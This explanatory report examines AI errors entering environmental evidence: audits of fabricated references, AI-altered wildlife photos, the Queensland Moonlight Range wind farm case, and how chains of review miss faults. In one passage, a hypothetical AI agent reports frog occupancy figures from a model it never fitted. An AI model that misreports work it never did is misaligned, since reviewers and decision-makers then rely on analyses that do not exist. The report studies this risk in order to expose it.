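Zeng and colleagues think the sentence about fluctuations may have had little influence on the simulated policy. The case also involved only one user and one demonstration, so it can't show how often people let such sentences through. But this user knew the field, had access to the data, and could have asked the assistant for the missing calculation. An official who receives only the finished report would have to go back to its author for the data or the calculation.

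### Where models matched people

Models do better when they sort documents into fixed categories. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o fill in an international survey of science and innovation policy, using web pages that national experts had cited. The experiment cost €447 and compared GPT-4o's answers with the experts' own for 845 policy initiatives in Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Spain and Türkiye.

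The paper reports 84–95% agreement, which is the share of initiatives for which GPT-4o and the experts had at least one label in common. GPT-4o had more chances to match because it assigned more labels. It assigned 2,336 labels for policy instruments, such as grants or tax relief, while the experts assigned 1,281.

Chance alone would produce some of this agreement. The experts chose about five of the 33 target groups for a typical initiative, and GPT-4o chose about six. Two random selections of those sizes would share at least one group about two thirds of the time, so the 95% agreement on target groups is less impressive than it looks. For policy instruments, random selections of two and three labels out of 28 would overlap only about a fifth of the time. The 85% agreement on instruments is therefore the stronger result, even allowing for some labels being much more common than others.

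Agreement was highest for clearly defined labels, such as tax relief for companies that invest in research, and lowest for vague ones, such as "public research debates". A monitoring agency could similarly expect a model to have less trouble recording that a management plan includes a fishing ban than deciding whether the plan is "ecosystem-based".

GPT-4o was much less reliable at identifying the policies' objectives. Its answers had no overlap with the experts' in about 36% of cases, and high overlap in 41%. Cole and colleagues explain that the model often described the steps of a programme where the experts gave its broader aim. Both answers can be true, but an evaluator who confuses a policy's steps with its aim may call a conservation policy successful because the government built all the planned fences, even if they saved no birds.

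Two features of the design make the model's results look better. Cole and colleagues left out initiatives with no web link or too little text, which ranged from 25% of the total in Germany to 47% in Türkiye. That was sensible for a survey tool, but the comparison therefore does not show what GPT-4o would have written about the policies with the least evidence. They also report a cross-validation score of 98 out of 100, but that test had a further-trained GPT-4o predict labels that GPT-4o had originally assigned. The score therefore measures consistency and would be just as high if the labels were consistently wrong.

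### Whether readers notice

Readers can prefer or trust a text without missing its errors. This makes it easy to overstate the evidence for the common assumption that polished writing has a halo effect, in which readers who are impressed by the prose also become more confident in the facts.

Readers' preferences are the simplest thing to measure. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific and technical fields compared summaries with versions that a model had simplified. They found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements and simpler in 70. Some of the simplified versions were less precise because the model had replaced technical terms with everyday paraphrases. In a monitoring report, the same kind of edit could turn "estimated occupancy" into "numbers", which would change the finding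 even though most readers would like the new wording.

*Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short summaries by models can be less readable than the abstracts they summarise. Researchers testing the effect of polish therefore have to check that their polished text is more polished than the text they compare it with.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) compares readers' perceptions of abstracts written by people, written by models, and written by people but edited by models. Such a comparison can show whether a model's involvement changes how much readers trust a text, but not whether they would catch an unsupported claim, since readers may distrust a sound abstract or trust a false one.

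Readers may also disagree about what a sentence claims. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and describes the interpretations as misaligned. A biologist might write "roads harm frogs" to mean that they often do, and a planner might rely on it as a claim that they always do.

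Even the researchers who study these errors mostly offer opinions about how readers respond. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Uwe Peters says that a generalisation can seem harmless or helpful until the reader realises it has changed the meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that models learn to overgeneralise because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident ones. Their evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview version when they tested it and overgeneralised less than most of the other new models.

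To measure how well people detect errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. Wu and colleagues had political scientists check 850 claims that a model had written and labelled for the benchmark, and the political scientists corrected three. The labels may have been excellent, or the checkers may have been too lenient. If the researchers had planted 50 wrong labels among the 850, the number caught would have helped to show which explanation was right.

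A test of the halo effect would also need plain and polished versions of the same report, each with and without an unsupported claim. Suppose officials flag the unsupported claim in 60% of plain reports and 40% of polished ones, and flag sound claims in 30% of plain reports and 10% of polished ones. Polish has then made them less suspicious of all claims, but no worse at telling good claims from bad. Without the figures for sound claims, the result could be mistaken for a loss of skill. The same design would work for a confident tone or a long list of citations, if only that feature differed between versions.

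Most of the people in these studies were not users of monitoring reports. Wu and colleagues' checkers were political scientists, the readers of simplified summaries came from various technical fields, and Zeng and colleagues had only one land-use specialist. None of the three studies measured how often ecologists or environmental regulators catch an unsupported claim. An experiment with regulators would also have to vary whether they receive the visit records with the report, because readers may be unable to spot some faults, such as an overlooked drop in detection, without those records.

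## Counts of invented references and altered wildlife records

Researchers have also looked for AI errors in work that is already public. In 2026 several teams counted fabricated references, and others have begun to find AI-altered photographs among the wildlife sightings that monitoring reports draw on.

### An excess over the old error rate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest total, an estimated 146,932 fabricated references added to four collections of papers in 2025. The collections are arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and PubMed Central, which archives biomedical journal articles. Together they supplied 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

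The team first searched for each title in two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that probably did not refer to academic work, and extracted the remaining titles again more carefully. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

A reference that fails all these searches may still be real. Some references failed before chatbots existed, because of odd formatting or because the databases did not cover the work. This failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues use it as a baseline and count only the excess. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 references failed in 2022 and 1,300 fail in 2025. The method attributes 300 of the 1,300 failures to language models, but does not identify which ones.

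By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. This excess would also grow if authors began citing more works that the databases miss. The evidence that AI is responsible is that the excess is larger in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in arXiv subfields where such writing is more common (a correlation of 0.44).

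The method also misses some fake references. It checks titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors can pass. It also accepts a title that several other papers have cited, even if nobody can find the work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of untraceable works that already appear in other papers' reference lists, so copying references may gradually make fakes look real.

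The annual total is partly a projection, because the data stop in August and the researchers assumed that the trends continued. PubMed Central contributed 8,140 fabricated references, almost two thirds of the August figure. The team had sampled only a tenth of PubMed Central's papers, with roughly 270,000 references a month. If 0.27% of those were fabricated, the sample would contain about 730 fabricated references, so the team must have scaled the result up about tenfold.

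### Judging references one at a time

In *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta reached a much smaller total by classifying each reference separately. They scanned almost 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dating from January 2023 to February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406. This is probably a slip, since Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the announcement from the lead researcher's university, also gives 4,046.

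The team kept only the 97.1 million references (77%) that had a PubMed identifier, a number unique to one paper in the PubMed database. Their software looked up that paper and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out harmless discrepancies such as a shortened title, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated. If the work existed under another number, the reference counted as an ordinary error.

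Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, and the system's precision was 91%, which suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabricated. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fakes the system missed, but it probably missed many. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit includes it only if the reference carries another paper's number.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to 18 February. The audit starts just after ChatGPT's release, so it has no true baseline from before chatbots, but 2023 may be close to one because papers take months to appear and the rate stayed flat that year. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that the researchers name other possible contributors to the rise, including paper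 mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

Journalists at *Nature* relied more on checking by hand. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how a company's AI tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the top 100 and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would cite such a work. The real number is probably higher, because the tool also flagged a few hundred lower-ranked publications that nobody checked.

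Some of the unclear cases cited regional journals in languages other than English. Ecologists often need these journals, which may contain the only survey of a valley's amphibians, so careless auditors could accuse them unfairly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, examined 904 references that software had not linked to a known paper and found that 239 also had no title match in a second database. The researchers treated these only as candidates. To avoid false accusations, they called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

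### Ordinary citation mistakes

People made citation errors long before chatbots. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, according to Topaz and colleagues, quoted by CIDRAP. With most of these errors, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, the reader can still find the paper.

Errors in real references are so common that they can distort a count of fakes. Among 10,000 medical references, about 2,500 would contain an error and, at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, 27 would be fabricated. If software mistook 1% of the flawed references for fakes, the 25 false alarms would nearly double the count.

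Some references are hard to classify even by hand. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited an article of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a link that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal has since corrected it. Auditors could count it as an invented article or as a garbled reference to a real preprint, depending on how closely they require the titles to match.

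Language models also add to the ordinary errors. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained mistakes. The audits of published papers don't count most of those mistakes.

### Why the totals do not match

The table adds an audit of language-technology conferences by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*.

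| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched references above the pre-chatbot rate | 146,932 in 2025, partly projected |
| Topaz and colleagues | References with a PubMed number that match no known work | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications citing at least one work that seems not to exist | 65 of about 4,000 from 2025 |
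| Sakai and colleagues | Conference papers with at least one fabricated reference | Nearly 300 from 2024 and 2025, mostly 2025 |

Two of these audits count references and two count papers, and they cover different fields and periods. Even for the same archive, PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in its open-access collection over three years.

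The two estimates still differ widely as rates. The highest rate that Topaz and colleagues report, from early 2026, is 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about one in every 6,900 references they could check. Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370. The lower figure excludes references without a PubMed number, and most invented papers should lack one. The higher figure may include real works that the databases missed. The audits that follow the problem over time all show rapid growth, with the sharpest rise beginning in mid-2024.

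None of these audits gives a separate rate for ecology. Zhao and colleagues chart environmental science separately, but they single out only the social sciences and computer science as having markedly higher rates. Their environmental papers come from PubMed Central, so the papers probably deal more with pollution and health than with wildlife surveys.

Monitoring reports also differ from journal articles in that they cite many agency reports and consultants' surveys. Topaz and colleagues excluded most sources of this kind. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more common in government reports, which lack the indexes and layers of review used in science. Fabricated references have appeared in such reports, but no audit has measured how often.

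Peer review removes few of the fabricated references in papers that journals accept. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references survived. The head of the company that worked with *Nature* says its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely check the references in those they accept.

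### Altered photographs in the sightings

An altered photograph can put a false record into the data before anyone analyses them. Scientists use millions of sightings that members of the public upload to platforms such as iNaturalist and eBird, often with a photograph as evidence of the species. In July 2026, Alexander Lees of Manchester Metropolitan University and colleagues warned in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that AI-generated and AI-edited images threaten these records. Their commentary, *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, appears to be the source for *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Undermine Scientific Research*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, classes the harm as already real.

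Lees and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an epaulet oriole from the Brazilian Amazon and asked it to "make this look better". The result looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, a North American species from a different genus. Ryan reports in *The Creatures Born From Code* that a similar edit by an iNaturalist user produced an apparent first record of the blackbird in Brazil. The platform has since hidden the record.

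An altered record is hard to catch because most of it can be true. The photographer may have seen a bird at that place and time, with only the species wrong. Fully invented animals also turn up. Ryan describes a willow tit in northeast Scotland that Lees recognised as fake by its deformed feet and beak, and a mantis, supposedly from Malaysia, that does not exist. Lees thinks edited photographs are much more common than complete fakes.

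Scientists have found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, on Brazil's WikiAves and in the Macaulay Library, which stores eBird's photographs, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. About 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images, or about one in 436,000, carry an AI flag, and roughly 600 of those are marked as fully generated. But Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, quotes the scientists acknowledging that many such images may go undetected.

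Nobody knows what share of altered images users notice, so the number of flags doesn't show how many iNaturalist holds. The total would be about 2,800 if users catch half of them and 140,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody has counted the images people altered with older software either, so we can't tell from the flags how much AI has added to the total.

Even a few false records can matter. A single false blackbird record can extend the species' recorded range by thousands of kilometres, although one mislabelled sparrow among thousands changes nothing. The usual occupancy models make this worse because they do not allow for false sightings. False images can also spread the error, because Merlin, an app that many birdwatchers use to identify birds, is trained on the Macaulay Library's photographs.

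eBird bans AI-generated images and AI "enhancement", but allows cropping and moderate sharpening. It labels excessively edited images "Over-edited" but leaves them public, and it hides images marked "Artificial" from public view. It may also hide all the records of contributors who repeatedly break the rules. In one example from its guidance, an AI tool removed the food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill and added a dark facial stripe that the species does not have. eBird warns that curators could easily miss these changes.

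iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains that when a user flags an image as wholly or mostly generated, the site hides it and downgrades the observation to "casual", which keeps it out of research databases. Users report misleading edits through a separate quality check. A discussion on the site's forum, *AI edited vs AI generated images*, points out that edited and generated images are hard to tell apart. A hidden watermark can reveal that someone used Google's AI, but not whether the AI altered a real photograph or invented the whole scene.

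### Faults that nobody can look up

These counts do not measure hallucinated analysis. Someone can search for the title of a fabricated reference, and an altered photograph may have an original to compare it with. There is no catalogue of analyses in which to look up an occupancy estimate that nobody calculated or a trend that ignores detection. Even with references, Zhao and colleagues consider fabrication less common and easier to detect than citing real papers for claims they do not make.

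In *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori tried to count paragraphs that were inconsistent with their paper's abstract, a problem closer to a fault in reasoning. They had five versions of two language models vote on whether each of 36,422 paragraphs from 1,994 conference papers was consistent. The share of papers with at least one inconsistent paragraph rose sharply between 2022 and 2023.

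Longer text samples could explain part of that rise. The average number of paragraphs per paper went from 17.5 in 2022 to 21.8 in 2023, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly flagged 5% of sound paragraphs, the share of papers with a false alarm would rise from 59% to 67%, even if the writing had not changed. A second measure, based on the proportion of inconsistent paragraphs in each paper, also rose, so length may not explain the whole increase. However, a paragraph can be consistent with an abstract even when both describe an analysis that nobody ran.

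Fabricated references might still be a warning sign. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often reflect broader problems with a paper, although some authors have shown that a translation tool introduced them and that the rest of the work was sound. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes. None of these teams reran the papers' analyses, so their audits cannot show whether a paper with a fabricated reference is more likely to contain a fabricated result.

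## Cases and routes into environmental decisions

In early 2025, Queensland's government invited comments on a large wind farm that the state had already approved. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a campaign group that opposes many renewable energy projects, cited a report on contamination at a wind farm in Oakey in its submission, but there is no wind farm near Oakey. The government later refused the project. Opposition politicians blame the refusal on invented evidence, but the minister gave other reasons, and it is hard to establish whether the false source affected the decision.

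### The Moonlight Range refusal

The Moonlight Range project was a planned wind farm with up to 88 turbines and a battery on farmland about 40 km from Rockhampton, at a cost of around A$1 billion. Pinsent Masons' *Queensland Moonlight Range wind farm project approval reversed by state minister*, a law firm's analysis, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | The state's assessment agency approves the project |
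| 16 January 2025 | Planning minister Jarrod Bleijie proposes to take over the decision and invites comments |
| February 2025 | A new state code for wind farms takes effect |
| 8 April 2025 | Bleijie "calls in" the project, which cancels the approval and restarts the assessment |
| 22 May 2025 | Bleijie refuses the project |
| October and November 2025 | Journalists and politicians question the group's references |

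The invitation was for submissions on whether the minister should reopen the case. Bleijie's office counted more than 550, of which 473 (85%) supported a review, according to the Queensland Government's *Community given a voice on proposed wind farm* (2025).

The false references came up at a Senate hearing on 12 November 2025. RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?* quotes Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator, telling the group that seven of the 15 references in its submission were "completely false". She described this as more than half, but it is 47%. Besides the Oakey report, she named a 2018 report by Queensland's Environmental Protection Agency, which existed only until 2009. Like the invented bacteria, which had a real genus and a made-up species, this reference mixed real and false details.

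The Oakey citation is worse than a wrong footnote because an invented source can imply an invented analysis, even when the person citing it gives no numbers. A real contamination report would normally rest on soil or water samples from around the turbines, compared with samples from elsewhere, so an official who accepted the citation would believe that somebody had taken those samples and found contamination.

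### The group's defence

Steven Nowakowski, the group's vice-president, told the senators that he had not written the submission and that their questions were a distraction. The journalist Chris Uhlmann, who appeared alongside him, objected that the senators were accusing a community organisation of disinformation "for making an error". The group later conceded that a large body of data might need "minor factual corrections", but said its broader claims about environmental damage were accurate.

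That defence separates the references from the argument, and it is partly fair. Wind farms do clear vegetation, which can be established without a report from Oakey, and Moonlight Range would have cleared 434 hectares. But a claim that turbines contaminate farmland depends on measurements. If the cited measurements don't exist and the group offers no others, the claim is unsupported and the fault isn't minor.

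Rainforest Reserves Australia's *Submissions to Government* credits a volunteer, Anne Smith, with a series of submissions and says she investigated the "mass species displacement" that renewable energy projects cause. An agency that received such a claim would need the surveys behind it, including records of where the species lived before construction. Smith also wrote the group's *Submission to the NSW Joint Houses Inquiry into Emissions* (Smith, 2025), which warns that planned changes to environmental law would entrench unequal rules for fossil fuel and renewable projects. Writers who contribute to several inquiries can save a lot of work by reusing material, but they will also repeat any unchecked references in it.

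The group has acknowledged using AI to write its answers to questions from the *Guardian*. Mellish (2025), in *Net Zero*, a speech to the Queensland parliament, quotes the newspaper's October 2025 article, in which Smith confirmed this when asked and called using AI "the most efficient way to review everything properly". Downie (2026), in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, gives the length of the reply as 1,500 words. The admission does not establish how the Oakey reference got into the earlier submission, although a chatbot is a likely source.

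### Did the submissions cause the refusal?

Bart Mellish, a Labor member of the state opposition, told parliament that Bleijie had scrapped the wind farm based on fake submissions written with AI. Ananda-Rajah told the group that its false evidence had led to the cancellation. Both belong to Labor, which opposes Bleijie's party, and neither cited a passage in the decision that relied on a false reference.

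Bleijie's stated reasons concern people and services, and none depends on a contamination report or a wildlife survey. He found that the application lacked strategies for housing the construction workforce and for dealing with the pressure on schools, childcare and health care. He also called the consultation by the developer, Greenleaf Renewables, "minimal and insufficient", and noted that the company had not shown its commitment to a community benefits fund. Greenleaf disputes several of the reasons and says it had been consulting local people since late 2021.

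RenewEconomy's *Industry slams axing of $1 billion wind farm as “highly political”* provides some evidence on the other side. The decision notice lists contamination among the objectors' concerns, along with bushfires, noise and the flickering shadows of the blades, and the government said it had considered "significant feedback" from residents. So the objections reached the minister, and one of them, contamination, is also a theme of the invented report. This does not show that the report caused the decision, because the government can list a concern without accepting it, and people worried about contamination before anyone cited Oakey.

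The number of objections might have mattered more than their contents. According to Mellish, Rainforest Reserves Australia gathered around 380 of some 470 individual submissions against the project. If that is right, and officials had set all 380 aside, the share of submissions supporting a review would have dropped from 85% to just over half. But the group gathered those submissions through an online portal, which does not make them fake. About 125 objectors were local, and only about 90 objections came by other routes, so at least 35 local people must have used the portal, and discarding everything that came through it would have excluded their objections.

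The minister said publicly that 88% of local residents opposed the project. According to the decision notice, the figure was 88% of the 142 local people who sent comments. If 2,000 people lived nearby, the comments would show that about 6% of them opposed the wind farm and leave the views of 93% unknown. Surveying only ponds with old records of a frog produces the same kind of error, with or without AI.

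The minister, Bleijie, paused three more wind farm applications in January 2025. He released two of them, Bungaban and Wongalee, after saying he was satisfied with their consultation, and the assessment agency approved both before he refused Moonlight Range. This fits his account that consultation was decisive, but it is weak evidence because the two projects also differed from Moonlight Range in other ways.

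Gonzalez and colleagues' rule for attributing a change in wildlife also applies here, so anyone who blames the false references for the decision has to show that it is harder to explain without them. The most useful evidence would be the department's working papers, which might show whether an officer relied on the Oakey report or dismissed it. Nowakowski told the senators that, to his knowledge, the state had not contacted the group about its questionable references before refusing the project. Officials may have failed to check the references, or they may have given the submission so little weight that they saw no need to.

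The project's backers have since sought federal approval. The state's refusal still stands, and according to the decision notice, nobody may appeal it under the state's planning law. The questions about the references became public about five months after the decision, too late for any answers to affect the planning process.

### What the Senate committee proposed

The hearing was part of a Senate inquiry into false and misleading information about climate change and energy. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2026) records that the inquiry accepted 243 submissions, including one from Rainforest Reserves Australia. Downie, a political scientist who testified to the inquiry, writes that this submission too described nonexistent wind farms and cited nonexistent academic articles. ABC News' *Rainforest Reserves Australia Questioned Over Submissions Against Moonlight Range Wind Farm* (2025)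 covers similar criticisms, involving nonexistent government agencies, of the group's submissions on the Queensland project.

The inquiry published replies from people and organisations that a submission had criticised, a means of correction the Queensland process seems to have lacked. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and Additional Information* lists a reply from Robert Brulle, an American sociologist who studies opposition to climate policy, next to the group's submission. Such replies help when a submission attacks or misrepresents a real person, but an article that does not exist has no author to complain, unless the reference uses a real researcher's name and that researcher hears of it.

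The committee's final report, Parliament of Australia's *The Integrity Gap* (March 2026), makes 21 recommendations, including money for regional journalism, research on misinformation and support for regulators. None deals with AI-written submissions. The committee discusses them in only one paragraph of its concluding chapter, Parliament of Australia's *Committee view*, where it suggests a framework for using and disclosing AI in submissions. For consultations on energy projects, the committee says the framework could include thresholds based on where people live and penalties for fraudulent work.

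Each of these ideas would catch some problems, but none specifically targets false references. Officials would learn from disclosure that software helped with the writing, but it also helps with many sound submissions. A location threshold would reduce mass campaigns from outside the area, but it could also exclude an ecologist from a distant university who had surveyed the site. It would not stop a neighbour from submitting an invented citation. Penalties for fraud usually depend on intent, and someone who trusted a chatbot may not have meant to deceive anyone.

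RenewEconomy's *Australia has a major climate disinformation problem* reports that three dissenting senators argued that restrictions on information amount to censorship. Matt Canavan, the leader of the Nationals, called the inquiry an attempt to bully people into silence. The majority shared some of this worry and warned against dismissing real concerns or stifling debate. The dispute has little bearing on reference checks. An official can establish that a report does not exist without forming an opinion about wind farms, and a wind company's submission would have to pass the same check.

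Checking the sources cited in planning objections takes less time than the number of objections suggests, because objections from one campaign tend to share sources and an office needs to look up each source only once. At four minutes each, the 15 references in the Moonlight Range submission would have taken an hour. The number of objections can be large. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, describes ObjectNow, a British service that lets people produce a detailed planning objection in three minutes. ObjectNow says it helped 50,000 people submit objections in 2025, mostly against wind farms, battery sites and pylons. If officials spent ten minutes checking each one separately, the work would take more than 8,300 hours, or about five people's working year.

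### Invented evidence elsewhere

A later *Guardian* investigation suggests that Rainforest Reserves Australia was not alone. According to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), the newspaper found at least 39 research documents submitted to Australian legislators that either summarised research incorrectly or cited invented references. The figure does not separate the two faults.

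The French headline calls the submissions government documents, but the article describes papers that legislators received while considering policy, including advice from experts and recommendations from citizens' groups. Parliaments publish many submissions without endorsing them. The count of at least 39 also comes without a total. One Senate inquiry alone published 243 submissions, so 39 could be a tiny share of all those that parliament received, though the true number of affected submissions could be much higher. A professor at the Australian National University warned in the article that legislators might make decisions based on evidence that does not exist. That fear is reasonable, but a count of submissions can't show how often this has happened.

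Politicians can also introduce the errors themselves. In September 2025, ABC News reported that Frank Pangallo, a South Australian politician, had inadvertently used AI-generated misinformation to support claims about a harmful algal bloom. *SA Liberals' Star Candidate in Spotlight After AI Algal Bloom 'Admin Error'* (MacLennan, 2025) treats the incident as an embarrassment for an election candidate. It is also the case closest to ecological monitoring, because claims about a bloom should be based on water samples and counts of dead animals. During an emergency, people can get an explanation from a chatbot immediately, while the official data may arrive weeks later.

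In May 2025, the US government published an assessment of children's health that covered environmental chemicals as well as diet and medicine. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Replacing a false reference does not show whether the claim ever had support, because the writer may have made the claim first and looked for a source afterwards.

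In October 2023, before chatbots became a common explanation for fabricated evidence, a Facebook post claimed that a University of Tasmania study had found offshore wind turbines to be dangerous to whales. The claim spread to national media and to parliament, according to the Senate committee's *Trust, resilience and transparency* (Parliament of Australia). The *Illawarra Flame*, a small local news service, investigated and found that the study was fabricated. Its reporters caught the fake because the post named a university they could ask. Nobody has shown that AI had any part in it.

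These cases show false sources and false claims reaching decision-makers, but none shows a hallucinated analysis changing an ecological decision. The cases are also a biased sample, because most of the faults that came to light were ones an outsider could look up. A trend that nobody calculated, in a report whose references are all real, would probably not have made the news.

### From a consultant's report to a permit

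Campaigners' submissions come from outside the permitting process, and officials may treat them with caution. A developer's environmental assessment has a more direct route into the decision. The developer usually hires a consultant, whose report goes to the agency. A specialist there reviews it and writes a shorter report for the decision-maker. If the project goes ahead, the permit and its supporting papers become background material for the next project nearby.

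Suppose a company wants to open a quarry near 100 ponds. Its consultant asks an AI agent to analyse data from three visits to each pond. The agent reports that a rare frog occupies 39% of the ponds, with a standard error of five percentage points, and that occupancy is no lower near existing quarries. But it never fitted the occupancy model that these results are supposed to come from. The people who handle the report on its way to a decision have very different chances of discovering this.

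| Reader | Material to hand | Faults the reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Visit records, code and execution record | An analysis that nobody ran |
| Agency's ecologist | The full report | A missing step, a contradiction or a false reference |
| Decision-maker | The ecologist's summary | Advice that does not follow from the summary |
| Next consultant | One figure and its source | Very little |

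Only the consultant is certain to have access to the material that would expose the fault, but the consultant used the agent to save time and may not check it. The agency's ecologist might ask for the visit records, but even an experienced reviewer has no particular reason to if the figure is plausible and the method suits the data. The decision-maker then reads, correctly, that the agency has reviewed the assessment, and can easily mistake this for confirmation that somebody has checked the calculation.

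The 2023 amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act, the main US law on environmental review, let a project's sponsor prepare the assessment under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. The law doesn't specify how thorough the evaluation must be, so an agency could rerun the frog analysis or just have a specialist read the report closely.

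Courts are a further but limited check. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference over the scope and detail of environmental reviews. This deference makes sense when experts have weighed real evidence and reached a debatable conclusion, but much less sense when there was no analysis. A challenger who could prove there was none would have a strong argument that the decision lacked a factual basis. That is difficult to prove because a court normally examines the record that the agency compiled, which won't include the execution record if the agency never asked the consultant for it.

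A hallucinated figure can stay in use after the decision it was produced for. Suppose the agency's planning strategy cites the quarry assessment for the 39%, and a road assessment cites the strategy. A third consultant finds the figure in all three documents and treats them as independent estimates, each with a standard error of five points. Averaging them would appear to reduce the standard error to 5/√3, or about 2.9 points. If all three relied on one real survey, the error would still be five points. In this example no analysis was done, and the extra precision comes entirely from repeating the figure.

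Sensible rules against duplicated work can make such a figure harder to correct. The 2023 amendments allow US agencies to rely for five years on the analysis in a programme-level review, which covers many projects at once, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. Someone has to look for that information, though, and a developer who can cite a published figure of 39% has a reason not to pay for another frog survey.

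A correction has to reach every document that used the figure. If the consultant discovers the fault two years later, the agency can amend the quarry file, but the planning strategy and the road assessment will still contain the old figure, and their authors may not know it has changed. An agency that recorded which decisions used each estimate could at least notify them.

### Three reviews with one blind spot

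Agencies often defend their assessments by pointing out that several people reviewed them. Additional reviewers catch fewer new errors when they tend to miss the same things.

Suppose each review catches 60% of the errors that reach it. If the reviewers' failures are independent, the first misses 40% of the errors, the second misses 40% of those, and the third misses 40% of what is left:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

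If three reviewers each miss 40% of the errors in a report, and their misses are independent, 6.4% of the errors get through. If all three miss the same errors, 40% get through, as with a single reviewer. A report with 50 errors would retain about three in the first case and 20 in the second.

Most real reviews will fall between these extremes. Suppose some errors, such as a plausible estimate that nobody calculated, are invisible to anyone who has only the report, and reviewers catch the visible errors independently. The next table keeps the success rate of a single review at 60% and varies the share of invisible errors.

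| Share of errors invisible in the report | Missed after one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If 30% of the errors are invisible, a single reviewer who catches 60% of all errors must be catching about 86% of the visible ones. That reviewer would do very well in any test that used visible errors. Yet the third review in that row removes only about one error in a hundred, because almost all the remaining errors are invisible to a reader of the report.

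A third reviewer would catch far more errors by rerunning the analysis from the visit records than by reading only the text. Suppose the rerun catches 60% of the remaining errors, whether or not they are visible in the text. The share that gets through then falls from 31.4% to 12.6%, instead of to 30.2%. The gain comes from having the records, so this reviewer need not be cleverer or more careful than the others.

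If the consultant, the agency and an outside auditor all check a report with the same language model, they could all miss the same errors. Using models from different companies should help if the models make different mistakes, but in Brown and colleagues' test, models from two developers overlooked collinearity.

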